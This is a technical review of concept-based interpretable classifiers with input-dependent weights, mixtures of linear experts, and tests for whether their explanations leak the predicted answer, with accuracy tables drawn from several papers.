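De Santis and colleagues argue that models of this kind lose accuracy because they represent each concept by a single number. This can't fully explain the loss in self-explaining networks, because their weight network takes the entire image as input. The smoothness penalty and the need to reconstruct the input may also reduce their accuracy.

Their solution builds on the *concept embedding*, a vector that represents one concept in one input. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues compute two such vectors for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. If the model assigns a concept a 0.1 probability of being present, it mixes 10% of the first vector with 90% of the second. A linear layer then predicts the class from all the mixed vectors. The vectors hold more information than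 single scores, but people can't interpret their individual numbers. A user can see which concepts the model detected but not how much each one contributed.

De Santis and colleagues instead use the embeddings to compute the weights of a sum over concept scores. Their image model classifies a photograph as follows:

1. To score a concept, the model multiplies its embedding of 128 numbers entry by entry with the concept's learned reference vector and adds up the results. A sigmoid function turns this sum into the probability of a score of 1, and the model draws a score of 0 or 1 accordingly.
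2. For each class, another network computes the concept's weight from the same embedding.
3. The model adds up weight times score over all the concepts and chooses the class with the highest total.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 128, and the reference vector for wings is (2, 1). An embedding of (1, 1) in one photograph and (1.5, 0) in another both give a sum of 3, and so a probability of 0.95. Because the embeddings differ, the model can still give wings a weight of 0.9 in one photograph and 0.2 in the other.

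Each weight depends only on its own concept's embedding. If a user changes a concept's score from 1 to 0, the other weights stay the same, and the total falls by exactly that concept's contribution. To switch a concept on, De Santis and colleagues change its score and also replace its embedding with the reference vector, so a concept added by hand gets the same weight in every photograph.

The embeddings come from features of the whole image. ResNet-18, one of the pretrained networks that De Santis and colleagues use, produces 512 features for each photograph, as many numbers as four embeddings contain. The embedding for wings can therefore also hold information about the beak or the background, and the model can use that information to set the weight for wings. The training does not prevent this, and it includes no smoothness penalty.

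Training aims to make the embeddings of the active concepts sufficient for a decoder to reconstruct the image, the weighted sum give the right class, and each concept active in roughly a chosen share of the images, such as 20%. Training compares this share with the concept's average probability over a batch of images. Comparing it with the probability for each image would push every probability towards 0.2, although a concept should be clearly present or clearly absent in an image.

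The average alone doesn't prevent this, because ten images at 0.2 have the same average as two at 1 and eight at 0. But the model draws its scores at random, so intermediate probabilities make its predictions noisy, and training probably favours probabilities close to 0 or 1 as a result.

De Santis and colleagues compare the model with a self-explaining network and with an unrestricted network. These are the accuracies with ResNet-18, in per cent:

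| Task | Concepts | Unrestricted network | Self-explaining network | Weights from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 10 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Sum of two digits | 10 | 73.5 | 59.6 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 57.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 30 | 57.6 | 38.2 | 57.8 |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
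| Bird species | 112 | 68.0 | 44.8 | 60.5 |

The new design beats the self-explaining network on every task, and by almost 20 points on Tiny ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues write that it loses at most 1–2% compared with the unrestricted network. This is true for six of the tasks, but it loses 7.4 points on bird species. With a stronger pretrained network, the gap on birds is only 0.6 points (78.1% against 78.7%), so the drop from building in the sum depends a lot on the pretrained network's features.

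They also ran a user study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions, half about the new model's concepts and half about those of BotCL, another model that learns concepts without labels. The participants had to find the one image in a set that didn't belong to a concept, choose an image to complete a set, and name a concept from examples. With the new model's concepts, participants were up to 25% more accurate at finding the odd image and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set. The names they chose for a concept were also more alike.

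These results show that its concepts are easier to recognise than BotCL's. The study didn't test the weights, so it provides no evidence that people understand the contributions or can use them. In another test, De Santis and colleagues flipped concept scores at random, which should sharply reduce accuracy if the predictions depend on the scores. Accuracy fell sharply on five datasets but hardly changed on skin lesions, so the high accuracy there is little evidence of how well the listed concepts explain the predictions.

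### The same design for text

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) use embeddings in a similar way for text in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*. One of their examples is a drug review that mentions side effects but adds that most other medicines have them too. To use invented numbers, suppose the review scores 0.9 for "effective" and 0.8 for "side effects". Fixed weights of 1 and −1.8 give a sum of −0.54, so the model predicts a negative review. If the model changes the second weight to −0.2 for this text, the sum is 0.74 and the prediction is positive.

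A large language model turns the text into features. In one version, it also scores each concept by answering whether it is present, so human concept labels aren't needed. The training loss penalises the absolute values of the weights, which favours short explanations.

Unlike the image model, the text model has an offset that depends on the input. De Santis and colleagues penalise large offsets to limit how much of the prediction bypasses the concepts. Anyone presenting such an explanation should still show the offset next to the contributions.

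The accuracies below, in per cent, are from an earlier version of this work, *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024). The first three datasets have human concept labels. For the depression texts, a language model chose six concepts, such as hopelessness and fatigue, and labelled the texts for them.

| Model | Restaurant reviews | Italian comments | Drug reviews | Depression texts |
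|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 88.8 | 75.7 | 63.7 | 97.2 |
| Concept scores with fixed weights | 71.4 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 50.3 |
| Concept scores with boosted decision trees | 83.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 | 86.9 |
| Weights from embeddings | 89.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 96.5 |

Varying weights clearly beat fixed ones, although part of the gap may come from poor training, since the results with fixed weights varied by 7 to 10 points between runs on the first three datasets. Boosted decision trees (third row) receive only the concept scores as input but can combine them in complicated ways, and they close most of the gap between fixed and varying weights. This part of the gain could therefore come from combining the same concepts more flexibly.

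The embeddings add another 4 to 10 points. If the trees come close to the best possible use of the scores, this second gain must come mostly from information in the text that the scores don't contain. That information reaches the prediction through the weights and the offset. Using it can be legitimate, as in the drug review, where the remark about other medicines is a good reason to discount the side effects. But the model could reach the same accuracy by recognising a positive review from its general tone and then choosing weights that produce the right answer.

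The explanations can also be very short. One review praises a restaurant's food but complains about the noise and feeling rushed. The model correctly predicts a positive rating, and its explanation is "+1 Good Food". A reader can't tell whether the model failed to detect the complaints or treated them as unimportant. A user study in the 2025 paper found the model's explanations more interpretable than those of two other models with concept embeddings.

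### Weights computed from the concept's name

A network can compute weights that don't depend on the input. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) computes them from the text of each concept. CLIP turns a phrase such as "a central quad or lawn" into a vector, and a second network turns this vector into one weight for each class. The photograph affects only the concept scores, so the weight of "wing" for a given class is the same whether the bird is flying or standing, and a single table of weights for each concept and class describes the whole final step.

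The purpose of this design is to let users change the list of concepts. A new phrase gets its weights from the same network, without anyone having to train a new final layer. To keep the explanations short, Du and colleagues pass each class's weights through a function called *sparsemax*. It subtracts a threshold from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to a number τ. With τ = 1, weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With τ = 0.2, only the first remains. (Du and colleagues describe a higher τ as leaving fewer concepts, but their algorithm does the opposite.)

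With about 30 concepts per class and a strong pretrained network, the model reached 80.5% accuracy on bird species and 80.6% on ImageNet, better than the other sparse concept models Du and colleagues tested. When they replaced the whole list with concepts from another language model, without further training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.2% to 94.9%, but it fell to 51.7% on ImageNet and 23.1% on bird species. They report that one pass through the training data is enough to adapt the model to the new list, but advise caution with fine distinctions such as those between bird species.

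A model with fixed weights can therefore do well if it has many concepts and good features. Varying weights are most useful when there are few concepts or when a concept's meaning depends on its context, as in the drug review.

### A new equation for every input

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists self-explaining networks both among linear models and among the exceptions to them. Both labels fit because such a model is linear when its weights are fixed for one input, but not across inputs. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, see this as a serious drawback. A model that computes new weights for each input produces a new equation each time, so nobody can inspect them all in advance.

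They illustrate this with the weight of "brown underparts" for the crested auklet, a small seabird. When they applied the 2025 text design to bird photographs, this weight varied continuously around zero, so the concept counted for the species in some photographs and against it in others. In their own model, which chooses between two linear equations, the weight can take only two values. A person can read both equations in full, but the network that chooses between them remains a black box.

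## Restricting the weights to a few shared patterns

When the weights can take any values, explanations of two inputs are hard to compare. If the wing has a weight of 0.5 in one photograph of a bird and 0.2 in another, the network may rely less on the wing in the second, or the weights may differ only because many sets of weights fit and training produced one of them.

A small set of weight vectors shared by all inputs makes this easier. If every photograph uses a mixture of the same two vectors, a person only has to read those two, and the weights for two photographs differ only in how much of each vector they use. This also leaves less room for arbitrary differences. With 50 concepts, unrestricted weights need 50 numbers per input, but a mixture of 16 shared vectors needs only 15, because the proportions must add up to 1.

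### A dictionary of weight vectors

The contextual explanation network of Al-Shedivat and colleagues has such a dictionary. From the context c, such as a satellite image or the text of a review, its weight network computes K shares p_1 to p_K, which are never negative and add up to 1. The weights for the attributes, such as survey answers or the topics of the review, are then

alpha(c) = p_1(c) · d_1 + … + p_K(c) · d_K

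Each dictionary entry d_k is a vector with one weight per attribute. Training adjusts the entries and the weight network together, and a penalty on the entries' absolute values keeps them sparse. Al-Shedivat and colleagues restrict the weights because an unrestricted weight network may produce unstable, overfitted weights, and because separate explanations reveal little about patterns in the data as a whole.

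In an invented example, a film review has scores for three topics, and the dictionary has two entries, one suited to family films and one to thrillers. The weight network computes shares of 0.8 and 0.2 from the text. A positive output means the review is favourable.

| | Topic score | Weight, family films | Weight, thrillers | Mixed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
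| Humour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Suspense | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Output | | −1 | 6 | | 0.4 |

The mixed weight for violence is 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 1 = −0.6. Each entry gives one topic zero weight, but the mixture gives all three nonzero weights, so sparse entries don't guarantee a sparse explanation.

The dictionary that Al-Shedivat and colleagues learned from film reviews has 16 entries, each with weights for 50 topics. One entry gives a topic about children and Disney a weight of 0.3 and a topic about sex and violence a weight of −0.2. Another gives them −0.2 and 0.2.

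The example leaves out the constant. In Al-Shedivat and colleagues' shorter paper, every entry has its own constant, and the model mixes the constants in the same proportions as the weights, so the resulting constant varies with the input.

### Mixing weights or mixing predictions

A mixture of experts, a design from 1991, mixes predictions instead of weights. Each expert, here a dictionary entry, makes its own prediction. Mixing the raw outputs gives the same result as mixing the weights, since 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 6 is also 0.4. The results differ when each expert's output is converted to a probability before mixing. With two classes, a raw output z gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so mixing the weights gives the review a 0.60 probability of being favourable. Mixing the predictions gives 0.8 · 0.269 + 0.2 · 0.998 = 0.41, so the model predicts an unfavourable review.

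Mixing the weights gives one list of contributions, while mixing the predictions gives one list per expert. Mixing the weights can also favour a class that no single entry would choose. Suppose two entries give three classes the raw outputs (10, 9, 0) and (0, 9, 10). Mixing the weights equally gives (5, 9, 5), so the middle class has a probability of 0.96. Mixing the predictions equally gives it a probability of only 0.27, the lowest of the three. The two kinds of mixing are the same when the sum approximates another network's raw output, as in the method of Chen and colleagues.

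### Error rates

Al-Shedivat and colleagues compared both kinds of mixing with plain networks. The errors below are percentages, and each range covers two choices of attributes (pixels or edge directions for the images, and words or topics for the IMDB reviews).

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model on the attributes | 2.98–8.00 | 48.6–60.1 | 13.3–17.1 |
| Plain network | 0.75 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
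| Mixture of experts | 1.10–1.23 | 11.7–13.0 | 12.2–13.9 |
| Contextual explanation network | 0.73–0.76 | 9.2–9.6 | 6.9–7.8 |

On images, using the dictionary barely reduces accuracy, and mixing weights works better than mixing predictions. On IMDB, the gain is large only relative to a weak plain network. The shorter paper, which is the source of the IMDB figures, also cites an error of 8.1% for an earlier network of a similar type, and the gain over that network is only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The longer paper reports lower errors for the contextual explanation network, 5.9% and 6.3%, but no new figure for the plain one.

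The context in all three tasks is the full image or text, so these error rates don't rule out answer leakage, in which the weights alone determine the prediction.

### Route, interpret, repeat

Instead of mixing patterns, a model can choose one for each input. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, use this to explain an existing network. They call the method "Route, Interpret, Repeat", and it works as follows:

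1. Train an expert and a selector together. Both take only the concept scores as input. The selector has to send at least a set share of the inputs to the expert, and the expert learns to imitate the network on them.
2. Subtract the expert's output from the network's output, and train new final layers to reproduce the difference on the inputs that no expert has taken so far. The earlier layers stay as they are.
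3. Treat the result as the network to explain, and return to step 1 with the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the inputs, or when accuracy on the rest falls below 70%.

The selectors output probabilities, which also determine how much each input counts in training. If the first selector gives a photograph a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.6, the photograph counts for (1 − 0.3) · 0.6 = 0.42 when training the second expert. After training, each input goes to the first expert whose selector gives it at least 0.5, so this photograph goes to the second expert.

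On two image collections, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Photographs and network | Explained network | Inputs covered | Experts | Experts plus remaining network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 88 | 90 | 86 | 84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 92 | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| Animals, ResNet-101 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 99 | 94 | 97 | 94 |

On three medical tasks, the experts covered 90% to 98% of the images, and their area under the ROC curve was 1 to 4 points below that of the explained network.

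Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't hurt performance, but their comparison favors the experts. The experts' accuracy appears to leave out the hardest inputs, while the original network's accuracy includes them. In the first row, accuracy on the 10% of photographs that the experts don't cover must be about 66% to bring the total down to 84%. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original network also does badly on such inputs. If it also scored about 66% on them, it was right on about 90% of the covered photographs, and the experts lose 4 points rather than 2.

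The method found different reasons for predicting the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert used a solid belly pattern, another a multicoloured back and a third grey legs, while a single model for all photographs gave the same generic concepts each time. In another test, Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on photographs with misleading backgrounds to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. It recognised 96% of the waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land, and an expert's explanation of one mistake included the concept "forest". After they removed the background information from the network and retrained the experts, accuracy was about 90% on both backgrounds.

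These experts give logical rules rather than sums. A rule might classify a lesion as malignant if it has regression structures and a blue-whitish veil. The rule has no weights or contributions, so it doesn't show how much each concept matters. Ghosh and colleagues note that other interpretable models can serve as experts, and a linear expert would have one fixed vector of weights.

Sums also tolerate errors in the concepts better than strict rules do. If each concept score is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the scores in a rule that requires 100 concepts are all right only 37% of the time. In a sum, one wrong score changes only one term. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis and colleagues tested models that choose among such strict rules. The models worked well with few concepts but were wrong almost every time on bird species and CIFAR-10, which had more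 than 100.

### How much the selector does

In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) train the experts and the selector on the true labels and use only the most probable expert for each input. They predicted a shop chain's sales from 30 features with 20 experts, which were either linear models or soft decision trees (trees that can be trained with gradients). The table gives the root mean squared error.

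| | Linear | Soft decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all inputs | 1,499 | 1,181 |
| 20 experts, linear selector | 1,299 | 821 |
| 20 experts, neural network as selector | 671 | 548 |

An ordinary neural network had an error of 458. With linear experts, about three quarters of the improvement came from replacing the linear selector with a neural network. Much of what the model learned about sales is therefore in the selector, which the explanation doesn't cover. In forecasts of electricity use, climate and transformer temperatures, however, a linear selector did about as well as a neural one.

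If the selector is linear, people can inspect its weights too. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses a linear selector to choose among experts of different kinds, including decision trees and linear classifiers. The selector in De Santis and colleagues' model is instead a neural network that takes the whole input.

De Santis and colleagues also compared their small set of linear equations with their earlier text design, in which the weights vary freely. The figures are average absolute errors on four tasks with numeric answers.

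| Task | Unrestricted network | Free weights | A few linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential function of an object's position | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Position of a pendulum | 0.14 | 0.77 | 3.04 |
| Arithmetic with two handwritten digits | 2.12 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Arithmetic problems in words | 0.79 | 0.74 | 2.63 |

The restriction raises the error considerably here, partly because these tasks involve sines and exponentials, which a few linear equations can only approximate. When De Santis and colleagues let each expert be a formula with these functions, the pendulum error fell to 0.33. The model with free weights also has an advantage in this comparison, because it has an embedding for each concept as well as a score. On classification tasks, the linear equations were competitive.

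Adding equations reduces the error slowly when there are many concepts. De Santis and colleagues prove that if M linear equations each cover an equal part of the space of n concept scores, the largest error is at most a constant divided by M^(2/n). Halving this bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many equations, which is twice as many for 2 concepts and 32 times as many for 10. Models of real data may need far fewer equations, since the bound describes the worst case.

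They found that using several equations helps most when the list of concepts is incomplete or when the right equation depends on the context. An arithmetic word problem is a legitimate case, because the text determines whether to add or subtract. When concepts are missing, the gain is harder to interpret, because the selector may be using information that no concept represents. Keeping the set of equations small limits how much of this information the choice can carry. A choice among five equations carries at most 2.3 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6. But if the answer is yes or no, a choice between two equations can determine it alone. Mixtures of equations have no such limit, because the shares can take any value between 0 and 1.

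### What users make of these models

Ismail and colleagues asked 15 people how a sales prediction would change if the inputs changed in a given way. Over 77 cases, the participants were right 69% of the time with explanations from linear experts and 42% with SHAP, a common method that divides a network's output among its input features. They trusted the linear experts' explanation more in 87% of cases and SHAP's in 6.5%.

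The question suits linear experts, because the sign of a weight gives the answer as long as the same expert handles the changed input. SHAP divides the output among the features, and these shares needn't match the output's slopes. The participants also saw explanations of two different models, and the one with linear experts was much less accurate (an error of 1,299, against 458). Still, the study shows that people can use a linear expert to predict what the model will do, and few studies of these models test this.

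*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) compared two designs against self-explaining networks. In group routing, people first sort the features into named groups, and each group has its own neural network, which receives only that group's features. A selector gives each group a weight, often zero, and the model adds up the weighted outputs. This resembles a sum of concept scores, except that each score comes from a network trained for the task. In feature gating, the selector chooses individual features, and a single network predicts from those alone.

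The table gives accuracies in per cent. For the online courses, where the task was to predict early which students would pass, the figures are balanced accuracies averaged over four courses.

| Model | Online courses | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.2 | 89.7 |
| Self-explaining network on features | 68.2 | 80.5 |
| Self-explaining network on learned concepts | 74.4 | 85.3 |
| Feature gating | 80.8 | 78.2 |
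| Group routing | 79.2 | 94.9 |

Both designs beat the self-explaining networks on the courses, but feature gating did worst on breast cancer. The course figure for group routing is slightly too high because Swamy and colleagues report the best of three groupings for each course. Using the grouping proposed by the language model GPT-4 for all four courses gives 78.0.

They then showed 56 teachers the predictions for four students, with explanations from each model, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

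| | Self-explaining network | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Weighted average | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.78 |

Feature gating, which used only about 10% of the 45 features for each student, had the highest overall rating. Group routing, the mixture of experts, was rated about the same as the self-explaining network, so the study supports short explanations more than mixtures. Self-explaining networks scored highest for completeness and lowest for conciseness. Swamy and colleagues caution that the presentation may have influenced the ratings, and that they had to rework the self-explaining network's explanations heavily for teachers. The ratings don't measure whether the teachers understood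 the models.

### Choosing and checking the patterns

Using more patterns can improve accuracy, but they take more effort to read. With one pattern, a contextual explanation network is an ordinary linear model, and with enough patterns it becomes as accurate as a deep network. For the shop sales, Ismail and colleagues got the best accuracy with 40 linear experts or 20 soft trees, and more experts made it slightly worse. But 40 linear models with 30 features each have 1,200 weights, which few people would read. It seems best to add patterns until the error on held-out data stops falling by much, and to report the errors with fewer patterns too.

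A hard choice of one pattern is easier to explain than a mixture, because the user sees one equation, and that equation is the same for every input that uses it. But near the border between two patterns, a small change to the input can replace all the weights at once, while a mixture changes gradually. A mixture can also indicate uncertainty. On MNIST and IMDB, Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that confident, correct predictions usually relied on a single pattern, while the mixture was often spread over several patterns when the model was wrong.

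Hard choices are also more difficult to train, because a choice that jumps between options has no useful gradient. De Santis and colleagues add random noise to the selector's values, divide them by a temperature and apply a softmax, then lower the temperature from 2 to 0.05 during training. Without the noise, values of 1 and 0 would give shares of 0.62 and 0.38 at the start and practically 1 and 0 at the end. After training, their model still draws the equation at random from the selector's probabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the same photograph can get a different explanation the next time. Taking the most probable equation, as Ismail and colleagues do, makes the explanations repeatable.

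Some patterns may go unused. In an artificial time series with three regimes, one of Ismail and colleagues' models used only two of its three experts. They discourage this with a penalty that averages e^(−k·U) over the experts, where U is an expert's average share of the inputs. With k = 10, an unused expert adds 1 to the total before averaging, one with 10% of the inputs adds 0.37, and one with half of them adds 0.007. The penalty therefore pushes the model to use every expert without forcing equal use. Removing it raised the sales error from 671 to 711, but the error varied by about 94 between runs, so the benefit is uncertain. Unused entries can be harmless. A sparsity penalty shrinks surplus entries to zero, and on household data from Uganda, a contextual explanation network with 16 entries relied on only two.

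Average shares can look balanced even when the weights are the same for every input. If every input uses an equal mixture of two entries, both averages are 0.5, but the model has only one pattern. The averages are also 0.5 if half the inputs use only the first entry and the other half only the second. One should therefore check how much the shares vary between inputs as well as their averages.

To find duplicates, one can compare the entries directly. These are the weights that four of the 16 entries for film reviews give to the topics that matter most:

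| Topic | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 14 | Entry 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad acting and plot | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Bad movie | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Great story | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Entries 1 and 14 look like versions of one pattern. The cosine between them over all 50 topics is about 0.76, where 1 would mean their weights are proportional. When entries are this similar, two reviews can have very different shares and still get nearly the same weights, so it's safer to compare the final weights than the shares. Ismail and colleagues add a penalty for experts that make similar predictions. One can also merge two similar entries and check whether the error rises.

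Entries with the same weights but different constants need a separate check. Choosing between them changes the output without changing any concept's role, so if a model has many such entries, much of its prediction may come from the constants.

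## Testing whether the weights can be trusted

A large constant is visible in an explanation. Weights that encode the prediction themselves are harder to notice, because the list of contributions looks normal. A reviewer should check for this first, because the check uses only numbers that the model already computes, and if the model fails it, the contributions mean little whatever the other tests show.

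### Answer leakage

Suppose two models distinguish cats from dogs by two concepts, pointed ears and a long snout. Every cat scores 3 for pointed ears and 1 for a long snout, and every dog scores 1 and 3. Both models predict "cat" when the weighted sum of the scores is positive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for a cat | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Weights for a dog | −1, −1 | 1.1, −1.1 |
| Output for a cat | 4 | 2 |
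| Output for a dog | −4 | −2.2 |
| A cat's weights with a dog's scores | 4 | −2 |
| A dog's weights with a cat's scores | −4 | 2.2 |

Both models are always right. But in model A the weight network has already classified the animal, and the signs of the weights encode the answer, so any positive scores would give the same prediction. Model A's explanations still look sensible, with pointed ears supplying 3 of the 4 points for "cat" and a long snout supplying 3 of the 4 for "dog".

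Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that a contextual explanation network can fail in this way when the context predicts the label well and the weight network is powerful. The network may then learn one weight vector per class. A dictionary does not prevent this, since two entries are enough for two classes.

An experiment with artificial points in three dimensions illustrates the problem. A point's height is the context, and its other two coordinates are the attributes that the explanation uses. Height alone separates the two classes perfectly. After ordinary training, a model with two dictionary entries used each entry for points of a single class, so neither entry's dividing line separated anything. With an extra penalty in the loss, each line separated the two classes among the points the model applied it to.

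The penalty rewards a high *conditional entropy* of the label given the weights, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the weights are known. Training estimates it on each batch of inputs as follows:

1. Take one input's weights and apply them to the scores of every input in the batch.
2. Average the resulting class probabilities.
3. Multiply the logarithm of each average by the probability that the model gives that class for the original input, add up the products and reverse the sign.
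4. Repeat this for every input and average the results.

Suppose a model gives an input a 0.99 probability of belonging to the first of two classes. If the input's weights also give 0.99 when combined with every other input's concept scores, the result of step 3 is 0.08 bits. If they give 0.99 with half of the other inputs' scores and 0.01 with the rest, the average probability is 0.5 and the result is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

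### What the entropy guarantees

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the scores add to the accuracy. If the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε, and the conditional entropy is at least δ, then

accuracy with weights and scores − accuracy from the weights alone ≥ (δ − 1)/log|Y| − ε

where |Y| is the number of classes. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to errors. If P is the error rate of someone who guesses the label from the weights alone, and H(P) is the entropy of the event that this guess is wrong, then

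H(P) + P · log(|Y| − 1) ≥ δ

The proof then replaces H(P) with its maximum, 1, and |Y| − 1 with |Y|. The maximum is 1 only for base-2 logarithms, so δ must be in bits and the logarithm in the bound must be base 2.

With ten classes and δ = 3 bits, the bound is 2/3.32 − ε, or about 0.60 − ε. Someone who saw only the weights would be right at most 40% of the time. With two classes, as in the film reviews and the household poverty data, δ can't exceed 1, so the bound is never above −ε and gives no information.

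The original inequality still works for two classes, where the term with log(|Y| − 1) is zero, leaving H(P) ≥ δ. If δ is 0.9 bits, P must be at least 0.32, so the scores add at least 0.32 − ε to the accuracy.

However, the batch estimate is not always a safe substitute for δ. It applies each input's weights to the scores of every input in the batch, while the bound concerns only the inputs that receive those weights. In model B, the label is certain once the weights are known, because only cats have weights of 1 and −1. The true conditional entropy is therefore 0, but the batch estimate is 1 bit if cats and dogs are equally common. The two agree when weights and scores are independent. Otherwise the estimate is too high, and the bound based on it is stronger than is justified. This matters most when the same photograph determines both the weights and the scores.

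### Reading the label from the weights and swapping the scores

Two direct checks avoid this difficulty. The *weights-only check* trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the weights and tests it on new inputs. If the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class, the weights contain little information about the label, and the model passes. If it comes close to the full model's accuracy, the weights could be determining the predictions, but they aren't necessarily doing so. The classifier would be perfect for both models in the table, although model B uses the scores properly. The classifier should be flexible, since a linear one could miss a nonlinear encoding of the label.

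The *swap test* settles such cases by combining one input's weights with the scores of an input from another class and recording which of the two classes the weighted sum predicts. Model B passes because it always predicts the class of the input that supplied the scores, while Model A fails because it always predicts the class of the input that supplied the weights. Real models will fall in between, so it is useful to report, for each pair of classes, the share of swaps in which the prediction follows the weights.

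If the sum imitates another network, one can instead compare the swapped sum with that network's outputs for the two inputs. If the swapped sum still matches the output for the input that supplied the weights, the scores have almost no effect on the sum.

Some swaps combine weights and scores that would never occur together, such as the weights from a photo of a flying bird and the scores from a close-up of a perched one. A wrong prediction after such a swap is weak evidence of leakage. The test is fairer when the swapped inputs have similar surroundings, or similar values of whatever legitimately affects the weights.

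Debot and Marra (2025) define a closely related measure in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A *side channel* is anything besides the concept scores that carries information from the input to the prediction, and they count input-dependent weights as one. Their Sidechannel Independence Score takes the opposite approach. It keeps an input's concept scores, averages the prediction over the side-channel values of many inputs, and records how often the predicted class stays the same, which would be 100% of the time for Model B.

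The score needs a baseline. If a model calls 80% of faces "young", a version that ignores the face and always answers "young" agrees with it 80% of the time. The number of test inputs matters too. With 1,000 inputs, the formula that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence. (Their own example gives 2 points, which would take about 4,600 inputs.)

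In experiments on photographs of faces and sums of two handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts contained everything needed and the last step was flexible enough to use it. The experiments didn't include weighted sums with varying weights, though one of the models computes a logical rule for each input, which is similar. Penalizing side-channel use can reduce it with little loss of accuracy. In a model that predicts "young" from facial attributes and some extra unnamed features, a penalty moved most of the weight to the attributes, while accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%.

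Debot and Marra treat all use of the side channel as a loss of interpretability, which is too strict for varying weights. A score of 100% would mean that averaging the weights over all inputs never changes a decision, in which case fixed weights would probably have been enough. A model may also need varying weights just to combine the concepts. For example, no fixed weights can express the rule that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The weights 1 − y_2 and 1 − y_1 can, and they depend only on the scores. To distinguish this case from one where the weights need other information from the photograph, one can train a second weight network that receives only the concept scores. If it predicts as well as the original, the original's weights don't need that other information.

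### Explanations that encode the prediction

The same failure occurs in explainers that choose features instead of weighting them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The value of a single pixel is not enough to identify a digit. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it picked.

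They prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature per input. They also note that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model can encode the answer in those parameters, so answer leakage can also occur in a weighted sum.

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a new predictor on randomly chosen features. Because the choice is random, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features were chosen and has to use their values. The table gives percentage accuracies on the digits. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, which also trains its predictor on random selections.

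| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 97.8 | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays. They put REAL-X first almost every time (average rank 1.08), and L2X ranked last on average (3.57).

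One can adapt EVAL-X to a weighted sum by training a predictor on random subsets of the concept scores, then giving it only the concepts with the largest contributions. If the predictor does much worse than the sum, the selected scores don't contain enough information to support the prediction. A good result is weaker evidence, because explanations can pass EVAL-X even if they ignore how the network uses its inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that pick the words statistically most typical of the predicted label, and these passed at every length from 10 to 100 words.

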